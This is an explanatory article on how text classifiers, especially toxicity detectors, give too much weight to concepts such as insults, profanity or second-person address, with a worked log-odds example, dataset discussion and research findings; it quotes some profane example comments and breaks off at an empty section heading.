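# Over-attribution to concepts in text classifiers: how too much weight on a concept causes misclassification, and how to detect it

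## What it means for a classifier to weigh a concept too heavily

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text to a category. Online platforms use classifiers to find abusive comments. Classifiers make some of their mistakes because one property of the text, such as an insult or an obscenity, influences the result so much that the rest of the text hardly counts. Researchers who study toxicity detection have recently called this over-attribution.

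A classifier that gives too much weight to swearing will flag both "Fuck you, you useless nurse", which is abuse, and "Fuck dude, nurses are the shit", which is a rough compliment. The abusive comment is invented, but the compliment is real. Surge AI, a company that sells labelled data, submitted it to Perspective API, Google's toxicity-scoring service, which gave it a toxicity score of 98.62%. Perspective also gave a score above 0.9 to 61% of the non-toxic comments with profanity in Surge AI's dataset, and to 87% of the toxic ones. The exact percentages are only a rough guide, because the vendor ran the test itself on its own data.

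### Scores, thresholds and errors

A classifier gives a text a score, usually between 0 and 1, for a target class, which here is "toxic" or "abusive". It labels texts that score above a threshold "toxic" and the rest "non-toxic". Whoever runs the classifier chooses the threshold, and the same model can behave quite differently at 0.5 and at 0.9. Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2023) point out in *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships* that a social media moderator who wants few wrongful removals may set the threshold high, while someone who wants to catch every instance of abuse will set it low and accept more false alarms.

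Researchers check the classifier's label against the true label, which is the one that human annotators gave. A false positive is a non-toxic text that the classifier labels toxic. A false negative is a toxic text that it labels non-toxic. Each kind of error has a rate:

- False-positive rate = non-toxic texts flagged ÷ all non-toxic texts
- False-negative rate = toxic texts missed ÷ all toxic texts

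On Surge AI's comments with profanity, Perspective had a false-positive rate of 61% and a false-negative rate of 13% at a threshold of 0.9.

The false-positive rate is a share of harmless texts and the false-negative rate is a share of toxic ones, so when toxic texts are rare, even a low false-positive rate can make many of a classifier's flags wrong. Suppose 80 comments in 1,000 are toxic, and a classifier has a false-positive rate of 5% and a false-negative rate of 25%. It catches 60 of the toxic comments but also flags 46 of the 920 harmless ones, so more than four in ten of its flags are wrong. An overall rate can also hide errors concentrated in one kind of text. If only 1% of harmless comments contain profanity, a classifier can flag 61% of those and add only about 0.6 percentage points to its overall false-positive rate.

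### The Civil Comments dataset

Much of the evidence on over-attribution comes from one set of comments, posted through Civil Comments, a plug-in that about 50 English-language news sites used between 2015 and 2017. According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "civil_comments"*, the platform's owners released the archive when it shut down. Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs Perspective, added toxicity labels from crowd workers. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) describes the resulting dataset of 1,804,875 comments, of which 8% count as toxic. The paper defines toxicity as anything rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that would make someone want to leave a conversation. The crowd workers rated each comment "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" or "not toxic".

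Each comment in the dataset has a toxicity value, which is the fraction of annotators who labelled it toxic, according to TensorFlow's dataset catalogue. *Reading Between the Demographic Lines* (2020) quotes the comment "This bitch is nuts. Who would read a book by a woman." Its toxicity value is 0.83, so about five in six annotators labelled it toxic.

To train a classifier, researchers turn the fraction into a label with a threshold of 0.5. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, found that 66% of the comments in the dataset have only four raters. For these comments, one vote changes the fraction by 0.25, and a two-two split gives exactly 0.5. Yue and Vance count such a tie as toxic. Garg, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Based Interpretability for Toxicity Detection*, put values below 0.5 in one class and values above 0.5 in the other, which leaves ties unassigned.

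Annotators also marked five subtypes of toxicity: obscene, threat, insult, identity attack and sexually explicit. Garg and colleagues use these subtypes as their concepts and count a concept as present whenever its value is above 0. A comment is therefore labelled an insult if even one annotator sees an insult, but it is labelled toxic only if about half of them see toxicity. Some comments "contain an insult but are not toxic" only because the two cut-offs differ.

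The annotators saw each comment alone, without the comment it replied to, so they could not tell when a harsh phrase was friendly only because of what came earlier in the thread.

### Concepts and words

In this field, a concept is a property of a text that people can name and that many different words can express. "Idiot" expresses an insult, and so does "I've seen better work from a kindergartener", though none of its words would be on a list of insults. An offensive word can also appear without an insult, as in the comment about nurses, where "the shit" is praise. A lexicon, a list of words that researchers take to express a concept, is therefore only a stand-in for the concept.

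Borkan and colleagues had people read comments to identify which social groups each one mentioned, because a search for identity terms would miss phrases such as "same-sex marriage". A concept may also need to be split into narrower ones. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap and colleagues separate swear words that refer to no group from slurs and other vulgar words that do, since readers may object to them for quite different reasons.

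Whether a classifier gives too much weight to a word or to a concept affects how the fault can be detected. One classifier may overreact to the word "damn" and still miss a politely worded insult. Another may overreact to anything belittling, however it is worded. Deleting words from a text will expose the first fault but may well not reveal the second.

### Two published definitions

In an appendix, Garg and colleagues say over-attribution occurs when a model "disproportionately relies on specific concepts", such as obscenity, which can lead to misclassifications. They add that a sentence may contain toxic words without being toxic. Their definition includes no standard for judging when reliance is disproportionate.

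Nejadgholi and colleagues instead use two logical definitions. A concept is globally sufficient for a label if every text with the concept has the label, and globally necessary if every text with the label has the concept. The concept they study, negative emotion, is not sufficient for abuse, because the sentence "We should admit that in our society, they are oppressed" contains a negative-emotion word and is not abusive. It is also not necessary, because an offensive joke can be abusive without any such word.

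In a particular sentence the concept may still decide the matter. Nejadgholi and colleagues give "I know these people. They are disgusting", where another word in place of "disgusting" might remove the abuse altogether. What holds for that sentence does not hold for the whole language, and a classifier can fail to learn the difference. A classifier has learned a false global sufficiency if it labels every text containing the concept as abusive, whatever the context. In terms of probabilities:

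- The classifier: P(flagged | concept present) = 1
- The true labels: P(abusive | concept present) < 1

Few classifiers will meet this condition fully. Nejadgholi and colleagues treat it as the end of a scale and measure how close each classifier comes, which makes their definition easier to test than that of Garg and colleagues, but also narrower. If a classifier flags 80% of texts containing an insult as toxic when only 40% of them are, it relies too much on insult by any ordinary standard, but it is still some way from treating insult as sufficient. False global sufficiency also covers only errors on texts that contain the concept. A classifier that misses toxic texts because they lack the concept makes a different kind of error, which is to treat the concept as necessary.

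### Too heavy compared with what?

The term "over-attribution" can be confusing because attribution already has a technical meaning. An attribution is the number that an explanation method assigns to a concept for a given prediction. It estimates the concept weight, which is how much the presence of the concept actually raises the classifier's score, and the estimate can be wrong. "Over-weighting" is a better word for a concept weight that is too large, since it describes the classifier and not the method used to inspect it. Garg and colleagues report a case where two methods gave obscenity opposite signs on the same group of misclassified comments. Both methods were applied to the same classifier, so at least one of the numbers must be wrong.

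Over-weighting also differs from spurious correlation. Nejadgholi and colleagues distinguish the two by whether the feature is relevant to the label. A spurious correlation typically involves an irrelevant feature that occurs with the label only because of some third factor. Identity terms are the standard example. In the Civil Comments data, Borkan and colleagues count 28% of the comments that mention homosexuality as toxic, compared with 8% of all comments. A classifier can learn this association and then penalise the word "gay". But naming a group is not hostile in itself, and the word appears in toxic comments because people attack the group, so its weight should be about zero.

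Insults are evidence that a comment is toxic, so a classifier should give them some weight, but not so much that it labels every comment containing an insult as toxic. Showing that a concept influences the classifier is therefore not enough to show a fault. The influence has to be too large, so every detection method needs a baseline to compare it with.

The most direct comparison is with the true labels. Take comments that are alike except that some contain an insult, and suppose annotators find 5% of those without the insult toxic and 45% of those with it. The insult then raises the rate of toxic labels by 40 percentage points. If it raises a classifier's average score on the same comments from 0.05 to 0.90, that is an increase of 85 points, 45 more than the labels justify. Real comments always differ in other ways too, and much of the work in this field goes into dealing with those differences.

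Other researchers compare the classifier with a human reader. Yue and Vance did this for second-person address, which language models mistake for toxicity. They asked Claude Haiku 5.5, an Anthropic language model, the same question as the crowd workers about 1.25 million of the news comments. The table compares the share of non-toxic comments that Haiku flagged with the share that a single crowd rater flagged. Yue and Vance judged that rater against the majority of the others.

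| Words such as "you" in the comment | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Single human rater |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 6% |
| Four or more | 51% | 10% |

The human raters also flag comments full of "you" somewhat more often, so only the size of Haiku's increase proves a fault. Part of the gap could come from a difference in threshold, because Haiku flags 22% of all comments and the crowd only 7.6%. Yue and Vance checked this on a 5% sample by making seven language models flag as many comments as the crowd did. The models still flagged harmless comments with four or more words like "you" 3.3 to 5.1 times as often as harmless comments with none. For the single rater in the table, the ratio is about 1.7.

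A weaker comparison is between one classifier and another. It needs no agreed right answer and is enough for choosing between three models, but it cannot show whether the best of the three is good. Nejadgholi and colleagues likewise warn against using their own explanation-based scores as absolute measures.

### Disagreement about the true label

The true label is a judgment, and annotators often disagree about it. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports that annotators disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts in HateXplain, a widely used hate speech dataset with the labels "hateful", "offensive" and "normal". In the test set, they disagreed most often on offensive posts (67.9%), compared with 35.5% of normal posts. In *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024), annotators were unanimous about toxicity in 66% of speech samples after the first round.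 They could not tell whether the speaker who said "you fuckers" was joking.

Toxicity ratings also depend on who the annotators are. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compares ratings from members of the group a text targets with ratings from outsiders. Outsiders rated texts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did.

Evidence on how well annotators agree about profanity is mixed. Pachinger, Goldzycher and colleagues (2025), in *A Disaggregated Dataset on English Offensiveness Containing Spans*, had students re-annotate 1,983 Wikipedia comments, most with four or five annotators each. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement was 0.57 on whether a comment was toxic but only 0.05 on which passages were vulgar. The annotators disagreed about words that are acceptable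 in some contexts and inappropriate in others. In *The Punjabi Geet Toxicity Dataset (PGT-FG)* (2026), however, four annotators who read 158 segments of Punjabi songs agreed more on profanity than on toxicity (0.84 versus 0.65 on Fleiss' kappa, a similar scale).

The tasks probably explain most of this difference. Pachinger and colleagues deliberately defined vulgarity broadly, to include any language unfit for civilised discourse, and their annotators had to mark the exact words. They also chose milder toxic comments, which one would expect to cause more disagreement. Deciding whether a song segment contains profanity is easier. People may well agree that a narrow concept is present but disagree about whether it is harmful. *AustroTox* (2024), a dataset of Austrian German forum comments, allows for this by labelling vulgarity separately from offensiveness.

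Pachinger and colleagues also examined 60 comments that three annotators voted "toxic" and two "non-toxic". In 41 of them, it was a matter of opinion whether the comment was an insult at all, and in five the toxic language was in a quotation. If one of the three had voted the other way, a classifier that flagged the comment would have been counted as wrong. Some of what researchers count as over-weighting must come from such close votes, and a large sample does not remove it.

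If annotators react too strongly to swear words, they may label friendly swearing as toxic. A classifier that reproduces their labels perfectly will have no false positives on friendly swearing when measured against those labels, even though it has learned the annotators' mistake. Finding the mistake requires a second set of annotators, or a reader who knows how the people in the thread talk to each other.

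## How training gives a concept too much weight

Training adjusts a classifier's weights in small steps until its scores match the labels on the training examples as closely as possible. If insults and abuse occur together more often in the training set than in the comments it will later classify, the classifier will learn too large a weight for insults. This can happen even when every label is correct.

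### A worked example

Suppose a platform has 10,000 comments. An insult appears in 1,000 of them, and 500 of those are abusive. The other 9,000 contain no insult, and 900 of them are abusive. A team builds a training set from these comments but keeps only some of them:

| | All comments: abusive | All comments: harmless | Training set: abusive | Training set: harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With an insult | 500 | 500 | 500 | 50 |
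| Without an insult | 900 | 8,100 | 300 | 8,100 |

The odds of abuse are the number of abusive comments divided by the number of harmless ones, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability p has log-odds of ln(p/(1−p)), so log-odds of 0 mean a 50% chance of abuse and negative log-odds mean a lower chance. Logistic regression and the last layer of most neural classifiers add up evidence in log-odds, so log-odds are the natural scale for measuring a concept's weight.

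In the full set of comments:

- Log-odds with an insult: ln(500/500) = 0
- Log-odds without an insult: ln(900/8,100) = −2.20
- True concept weight: 0 − (−2.20) = 2.20

In the training set:

- Log-odds with an insult: ln(500/50) = 2.30
- Log-odds without an insult: ln(300/8,100) = −3.30
- Learned concept weight: 2.30 − (−3.30) = 5.60

Over-weighting is the learned concept weight minus the true one, here 5.60 − 2.20 = 3.40. An insult multiplies the odds of abuse by 9 in the full set and by 270 in the training set. A classifier whose only input was whether a comment contained an insult would score comments with one at 0.91 and the rest at 0.04. The correct scores are 0.50 and 0.10.

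The excess factor of 30 comes directly from the team's choices. They kept one in ten of the harmless comments with an insult, which multiplies the odds ratio by 10, and one in three of the abusive comments without an insult, which multiplies it by 3. The logarithm of 30 is 3.40. More generally, if k is the share of each kind of comment that the team keeps:

Over-weighting = ln[(k abusive, insult × k harmless, no insult) ÷ (k harmless, insult × k abusive, no insult)]

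Some unbalanced samples therefore leave the concept weight unchanged. If a team discards harmless comments at random to even out the two classes, the same factor appears in the numerator and denominator and cancels out. The same happens if the team collects extra comments with insults, whatever their label. The concept weight changes only when the choice of comments depends on the combination of concept and label.

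A concept's true weight also depends on the population of texts. Kocak, Yang and colleagues (2025) note in *CURE* that most humorous film reviews in a standard dataset are positive, and argue that a classifier may as well use this association if it will later classify the same kind of reviews. Likewise, a weight of 5.60 for insults would be correct on a platform where people hardly ever insult each other in fun.

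The calculation gives the weight that a classifier learns if the concept is its only evidence. Real classifiers read the whole text and may rely on the concept less. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on the same sentence pairs to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Three patterns of wording in the data were associated with contradiction, with odds ratios between 3.35 and 8.05. Ravuru and Srivastava had another language model rewrite the pairs to remove the pattern but keep the meaning. BERT's probability for contradiction fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while RoBERTa's changed by less than 3 points, too little to distinguish from zero. BERT had therefore learned to give these patterns weight, while RoBERTa, trained on the same data, gave them hardly any.

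### How a training set becomes skewed

Abuse is rare in ordinary comments, so researchers often look for it by searching for slurs and swear words. How this affects the concept's weight depends on how they choose the harmless examples. If they find abusive comments by keyword and pick harmless ones at random, they miss most of the abusive comments without keywords, and the weight of the keywords goes up. If they search for both kinds by keyword, the formula above gives no over-weighting, but the classifier then has few examples of abuse without keywords to learn from.

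*Hidden behind the obvious* (2022) reports that keyword filtering makes slurs and profanity more frequent in a dataset, and that classifiers trained on it are worse at detecting implicit abuse, meaning abuse without insults, slurs or obscenities. It suggests sampling from particular communities, such as forums, instead, but says that better sampling will not solve the whole problem because part of it lies in abusive language itself. This fits the worked example, where the true weight of an insult is 2.20 rather than zero.

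The survey *Confronting Abusive Language Online* (2020) reports that some abuse datasets contain mostly explicit abuse, while others contain mostly implicit abuse, such as stereotypes. Classifiers trained on explicit abuse did well on other datasets of explicit abuse. A team that tests its classifier on a second dataset with the same skew may therefore see good results and miss the over-weighting. The survey also cites research in which the source of the texts affected how well classifiers transferred to new data more than the sampling method did.

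Harmless examples with the concept can also be scarce for other reasons. Moderators may have deleted friendly insults along with hostile ones, or annotators may have labelled the friendly ones as abuse. If annotators in the worked example labelled 400 of the 500 harmless insults as abusive, the log-odds of abuse for comments with an insult would rise from 0 to 2.20 and the concept weight would double to 4.40, even though no comments were missing.

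When few harmless examples contain the concept, their exact number has a large effect on the learned weight. With 5 harmless insults in the training set instead of 50, the learned weight would be 7.90 instead of 5.60. With none, the best-fitting weight would be infinite, and only penalizing large weights or stopping training early would limit the learned weight.

A classifier can also give one concept the weight that should go to another. Suppose nearly every comment with profanity in a training set also contains an insult, and 90% of these comments are abusive. The classifier can fit the labels equally well by putting the weight on the insult, the profanity or both. If it puts much of the weight on profanity, it will give high scores to comments that contain profanity but no insult.

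In Ravuru and Srivastava's results for Civil Comments, much of the apparent effect of interjections on BERT's toxicity predictions probably came from the features around them. Removing interjections together with other suspect features of a comment lowered BERT's toxicity probability by 24 points, but removing only the interjections did not lower it by a statistically significant amount.

Using a looser cut-off for the concept than for the target class, as Garg and colleagues do, causes a different problem, because unclear examples of the concept can hide how often clear ones belong to the class. Suppose 400 comments contain a clear insult and 320 of them are toxic, while another 600 contain something that only one annotator considered an insult and 60 of them are toxic. The loose cut-off counts both groups, so 38% of the comments with an insult are toxic. Counting only clear insults gives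 80%.

A classifier that correctly gives clear insults an average score of 0.80 will look much too severe compared with a baseline of 38%. Ordinary training doesn't use the concept labels, so the loose cut-off distorts the baseline but doesn't change the classifier. The cut-off can skew training only if a team uses the concept labels to select or weight the training texts.

### Why the weight attaches to a concept and not only to words

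A neural classifier turns each text into a list of numbers, called its representation. The last layer multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to get the log-odds. Let h₁ be the representation of a training text, y its label (1 for abusive, 0 for harmless) and p the classifier's current score for it. One training step adds η(y − p)h₁ to the last layer's weights, where η is a small step size. The log-odds of any other text, with representation h₂, then change by:

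η(y − p)(h₁ · h₂)

The product h₁ · h₂ is large when the two representations point in a similar direction. So if a model represents "idiot" and "moron" similarly, training on an abusive comment that contains "idiot" also raises the score of comments that contain "moron", even if "moron" never occurs in the training set.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models*, looked for this kind of similarity in Amazon shoe reviews. They took the words most strongly associated with each of three concepts (size, colour and style) and passed them through DistilBERT, a small language model they had fine-tuned to predict the reviewers' ratings. When they grouped the words by the similarity of their representations, they got four small clusters, each for one concept. The words for size included "small", "sizing" and "9m", which comparing spelling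 alone probably wouldn't group together.

Ravuru and Srivastava found similar evidence in film reviews. Lists of words such as "terrible" and "superb" predicted a review's sentiment with an average odds ratio of about 5. Yet when a language model rewrote reviews to avoid the words on a list, BERT's probabilities changed by less than one percentage point on average. They conclude that BERT had not exploited these words. But the method requires rewrites to keep the meaning, so BERT could presumably still infer the sentiment from the remaining words. If so, BERT gave weight to sentiment in general rather than to any one list of sentiment words.

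Fine-tuning can also make the representation of an irrelevant word more similar to those of relevant words. Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, fine-tuned RoBERTa on Civil Comments after removing every non-toxic comment that contained the word "people". The nearest neighbours of "people" (the words with the most similar representations) included "women", "things" and "person" before fine-tuning, and "stupidity", "damn" and "idiots" afterwards.

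To put a number on the shift, Chew and colleagues took the 100 nearest neighbours from before and after fine-tuning and gave them to a reference classifier trained on unfiltered comments. They averaged the change in its toxicity probability:

- After fine-tuning on the filtered comments: 28.72 points
- After fine-tuning on unfiltered comments: 2.79 points

The classifier trained on the filtered comments correctly classified only 50.3% of ordinary comments containing "people", no better than guessing, while the one trained on unfiltered comments correctly classified 82.2%. When Chew and colleagues froze RoBERTa, so that training could change only the last layer, accuracy rose to 70.3%. The shift in the representations seems to cause much of the drop in accuracy, but the last layer can learn a false association without it.

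A parallel experiment with Amazon reviews shows that a weight does not always spread to similar words. Chew and colleagues kept only the negative reviews among those containing "movie", and the neighbours of "movie" changed by 67.4 points on the same measure. The neighbours of "film" changed by only 0.03 points, although "film" was initially among the nearest neighbours of "movie". The reviews containing "film" were not filtered and presumably still included many positive ones, which would have given the classifier evidence for separating the two words. A training set skewed for a whole concept, such as one collected by searching for insults, provides no such evidence.

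The filter in these experiments left no counterexamples. Chew and colleagues also tried weaker filters, in which 80% or 90% of the reviews with the chosen word had the same label, and saw the same movement to a lesser degree. It also occurred in Civil Comments without any filter, where the neighbours of "Canada" changed from "Spain" and "Australia" to "hypocrisy" and "idiots". However, the chosen words and "Canada" are irrelevant to the label. The experiments therefore show how a classifier comes to give weight to irrelevant words, and only by analogy how it comes to give too much weight to an insult, which is relevant.

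### Training on deliberately skewed data

Zhou and colleagues tested the effect of skew by training the same model twice, on an original dataset and on a skewed version of it. They used four sets of reviews: shoes from Amazon, films from IMDB, businesses from Yelp and restaurants from the CeBaB dataset. For each set, they chose three concepts that should not affect the rating, such as food or music. CeBaB came with human concept labels, and GPT-3.5 labelled the other three sets. On CeBaB's "service" concept, GPT-3.5 matched the human labels 90.4% of the time.

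To skew a dataset, the researchers took the texts that contained a concept, found the more common sentiment among them, and removed those with the other sentiment. Afterward, every restaurant review in the CeBaB training data that mentioned food was positive. They left the reviews that didn't mention food unchanged.

Their measure of the result is Bias@C. For each label, they take the classifier's accuracy on texts with the concept and subtract its accuracy on texts without it. With two classes, Bias@C is this difference for class 1 minus the difference for class 0. Accuracy on class 1 is the true-positive rate (TPR), the share of texts in the target class that the classifier recognises. Accuracy on class 0 is 1 minus the false-positive rate (FPR). Therefore:

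- Difference for class 1 = TPR with concept − TPR without
- Difference for class 0 = (1 − FPR with concept) − (1 − FPR without) = FPR without − FPR with concept
- Bias@C = (TPR with concept − TPR without) + (FPR with concept − FPR without)

Suppose a classifier recognises 90% of the positive reviews that mention food and 80% of those that do not. It also labels as positive 15% of the negative reviews that mention food and 10% of those that do not. Bias@C is the sum of the gaps in the true-positive and false-positive rates, 10 + 5 = 15 percentage points. If texts with the concept are just easier to classify, the true-positive rate goes up and the false-positive rate goes down, so the two gaps at least partly cancel. A positive value means the concept pushes the classifier towards class 1, and a negative value means it pushes towards class 0.

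The right value of Bias@C is zero for a concept such as food, but usually not for an insult. In the worked example, a classifier with the correct concept weight and no other information gives comments with an insult an average score 40 points higher than the rest, both among abusive comments and among harmless ones. Its Bias@C, calculated from average scores, is therefore 80, which is the baseline for this example. The classifier with the excess weight gets 175.

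The table gives selected results for DistilBERT. CeBaB and the shoe reviews have five ratings instead of two classes, and their Bias@C is an average over pairs of ratings, so their values are not directly comparable with those for IMDB and Yelp.

| Dataset and concept | Sentiment kept in skewed data | Bias@C, original data | Bias@C, skewed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CeBaB, food | Positive | −0.71 | 14.94 |
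| Amazon shoes, colour | Positive | 1.38 | 14.99 |
| IMDB, acting | Positive | 3.70 | 8.69 |
| IMDB, music | Positive | 12.07 | 8.25 |
| Yelp, food | Positive | 3.42 | 3.93 |
| Yelp, service | Negative | 2.44 | −3.85 |

For 11 of the 12 concepts, Bias@C moved in the direction of the skew. The exception is music in film reviews, where it fell from 12.07 to 8.25 even though every review with music in the skewed data was positive. Most reviews with music were already positive in the original data, so the filter had less to remove, and the drop may just be variation between training runs. The original value of 12.07 is evidence that a widely used dataset can produce a strong bias without being deliberately skewed.

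On test sets with balanced labels, Zhou and colleagues found that average accuracy fell from 79.38% to 74.31% on texts with the concept and from 78.08% to 76.56% on texts without it. Nearly all of the fall came from the two datasets with five ratings. On IMDB and Yelp, accuracy on texts with the concept fell by less than one point on average. Part of the loss elsewhere may have occurred because skewing a dataset also makes it smaller. For the food concept in CeBaB, accuracy fell by 16 points on reviews that mention food, but also by 8 points on those that do not.

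The biggest effect was in a different task, answering yes-or-no questions about a passage, where Bias@C for the concept "history" rose from 5.21 to 50.63. DistilBERT had only about 2,400 training examples for this task and answered about 60% of the questions correctly even with the original data. A classifier that has learned little else about a task probably relies more on any shortcut in the data.

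Zhou and colleagues also checked whether the bias came from a few words. They masked the ten words most associated with each concept and retrained DistilBERT. Across eight concepts, the average size of Bias@C fell only from 4.90 to 4.41, whereas adding generated counterexamples to the training data reduced it to 2.74. The bias therefore did not depend mainly on those ten words. But a concept such as music has far more than ten associated words, and some of the remaining bias could come from other individual words.

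The skewed reviews had less effect on Llama 2, a larger model with 7 billion parameters. Averaged over the 12 concepts, its Bias@C moved 1.8 points in the direction of the skew, compared with 6.3 for DistilBERT. The difference may not be due to size, because Zhou and colleagues retrained all of DistilBERT but adjusted only a small set of added parameters for Llama 2. Llama 2 was also biased with the original data. Its Bias@C for style in shoe reviews was 16.01, compared with 11.56 for DistilBERT.

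### Skewed examples in a prompt

A language model can also classify texts without further training if the prompt includes a few labelled examples. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 eight examples in each prompt. In the skewed prompts, the four examples with the concept all had one label and the four without it all had the other. In the balanced prompts, each group had a mix of both labels.

The skewed prompts usually increased the bias, but much less than skewed training did. For food in CeBaB, Bias@C rose from 0.66 to 3.24, and average accuracy on texts with the concept hardly changed (76.80% and 76.42%). Zhou and colleagues suggest that eight examples are too few to create a strong association. Balanced examples did not remove existing bias. For style in shoe reviews, Bias@C was 11.58 with balanced prompts and 12.56 with skewed ones.

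### Evidence from newer studies

DistilBERT, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 are old models. The closest later test is by Kocak and colleagues, who used GPT-4o to name the main concept of each IMDB and Yelp review. They trained classifiers on reviews about the concepts most closely tied to one sentiment and tested them on reviews about the concepts least tied to either. On IMDB, RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 88.50% on new reviews like those it was trained on to 78.83% on reviews about the least tied concepts. Across three models and both datasets, the drop ranged from 2.3 to 9.7 percentage points.

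The two groups of reviews were about different concepts, so the classifiers may have lost accuracy partly because the subjects were unfamiliar. Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem by testing on the same concepts after both kinds of training. Kocak and colleagues also tested a Llama 3 model with 1 billion parameters, but only to see whether their correction improved its accuracy. On IMDB, accuracy rose from 70.67% to 73.83%.

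In 2026, Ravuru and Srivastava tested ten features on Civil Comments, again with BERT and RoBERTa. Derogatory terms such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect. Removing them lowered the toxicity probability by about 66 percentage points in both models. Removing frequent use of "you" lowered it by about 40 points. These figures are upper limits because the edits also removed other suspect features. Part of the drop for derogatory terms is also correct, because a comment is often less toxic without its insult.

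Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, compared language models trained on data with a misleading association in 10% or 90% of the examples. The models often did worse at 90%, but not always, and the best training method depended on the task. The tasks were mathematics, following instructions and answering questions about documents, so the results are weak evidence about how much weight a classifier gives a concept. Yue and Vance found excessive reliance on "you" in much newer language models, but they tested finished models and did not vary the training data, so they could not determine whether a skewed training set was the cause.

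## How the excess weight becomes false positives and false negatives

Too much weight on insults doesn't cause an error when the rest of the comment supports the same label. A comment that is hostile throughout scores high with or without the excess weight. Errors occur when the concept and the context support different labels, because the context then has to offset a weight that is too large.

### Two comments from the worked example

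After training on the skewed sample from the platform's 10,000 comments, the classifier starts from log-odds of 2.30 for a comment with an insult and −3.30 for one without. The correct values are 0 and −2.20. Suppose the classifier also reads the context and has learned the right weight for it. We also assume that context adds evidence independently, so a phrase changes the log-odds by the same amount whether or not the comment contains an insult.

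One commenter quotes an insult to complain about it: "He called the referee an idiot, which was out of line." The context is evidence against abuse, worth −1.5. Another commenter is abusive without using an insult: "Some people should leave the thinking to others." Here the context is evidence of abuse, worth +2.5.

| | Correct weights | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| Quoted insult (harmless) | 0 − 1.5 = −1.5, score 0.18 | 2.30 − 1.5 = 0.80, score 0.69 |
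| Implicit abuse | −2.20 + 2.5 = 0.30, score 0.57 | −3.30 + 2.5 = −0.80, score 0.31 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the correct weights get both comments right and the learned weights get both wrong.

The two errors come from different gaps in the training set. Leaving out harmless insults raised the log-odds of every comment with an insult by ln 10, or 2.30. Leaving out abusive comments without an insult lowered the log-odds of every comment without one by ln 3, or 1.10. If the team had dropped only the harmless insults, the classifier would still flag the complaint about the referee but would catch the sneer. The same amount of over-weighting can show up mainly as false positives, mainly as false negatives, or as both.

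Assuming independence is a simplification, because quotation marks matter a lot around "idiot" and hardly at all around "referee". A neural classifier can learn such combinations if it is trained on enough examples, but this training set contains only 50 harmless insults.

### Moving the threshold

A platform that gets too many complaints about wrongful removals can raise the threshold. The table shows how much contextual evidence a comment needs before the classifier flags it.

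| Weights and threshold | With an insult | Without an insult |
|---|---|---|
| Correct weights, 0.5 | 0 | 2.20 |
| Learned weights, 0.25 | −3.40 | 2.20 |
| Learned weights, 0.5 | −2.30 | 3.30 |
| Learned weights, 0.7 | −1.46 | 4.14 |
| Learned weights, 0.9 | −0.11 | 5.49 |

At a threshold of 0.9, the classifier handles comments with an insult almost correctly but misses nearly all implicit abuse. At 0.25, it handles comments without an insult correctly but flags almost anything with an insult. With the learned weights, the two columns differ by 5.60, the learned concept weight, at every threshold.

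No single threshold can classify both example comments correctly, because the harmless one has the higher score. The platform could classify both correctly with two thresholds, about 0.91 for comments with an insult and 0.25 for the rest. But it would need a reliable way to tell which comments contain an insult, and it would need to know how large the excess weight is.

### Harmless texts that classifiers flag

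Whether a harsh word is abusive often depends on its target. In *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) labeled posts about otome games, which are romance games with a mostly female audience. Under their rules, "this banner is garbage" is harmless criticism of an in-game promotion, while "the people who made this banner are garbage" is toxic. A classifier that relies only on the word "garbage" would give both sentences the same label and so get one of them wrong.

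The classifier's false positives include profanity used for emphasis, such as "Okay but what the fuck was that ending" on Reddit. On Weibo, a Chinese social network, players grumble about a company they call "Dog-Paper Games", and the classifier sometimes mistook playful insults like this one for abuse.

People who report or object to abuse often have to quote it. A player who asks why a game item is named after a slur will probably use the slur in the question. So false positives can affect the people moderation is supposed to protect.

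Reclaimed slurs are harder still, because the same word can be an attack from an outsider and express pride or friendship within the group. For *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) collected 300 posts, each with a slur against Black people, gay people or women, and had 21 members of these communities label them. The annotators answered twice whether they would report each post, once assuming the author belonged to the group and once assuming the author did not. Perspective's scores were closer to the answers for an outsider for the slurs against Black people and gay people, but not for the slur against women.

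The annotators often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.21 for the slur against women, 0.15 for the slur against gay people and 0.06 for the slur against Black people, which is close to chance. Many of these posts have no agreed label against which to judge a classifier's output.

*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight later systems on the same posts, four built for moderation and four general language models such as GPT-4o. None agreed reliably with the annotators, and all did worst on a slur that Black communities have reclaimed. The annotators also agreed least about that slur, so part of this failure may come from the labels. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt changed the models' explanations more than their decisions.

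Ordinary slang can also cause false positives. *SLAyiNG* (2025) reports that HateBERT, a BERT model for detecting hate speech, flagged 31.16% of the examples in its dataset of queer slang, all of which are harmless. A simpler classifier used to filter the Dolma text collection flagged 7.81%. Examples with reclaimed slurs scored highest. It's hard to say how many of these false positives the slang itself causes without the rates for other harmless text from the same sources.

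### Abusive texts that classifiers miss

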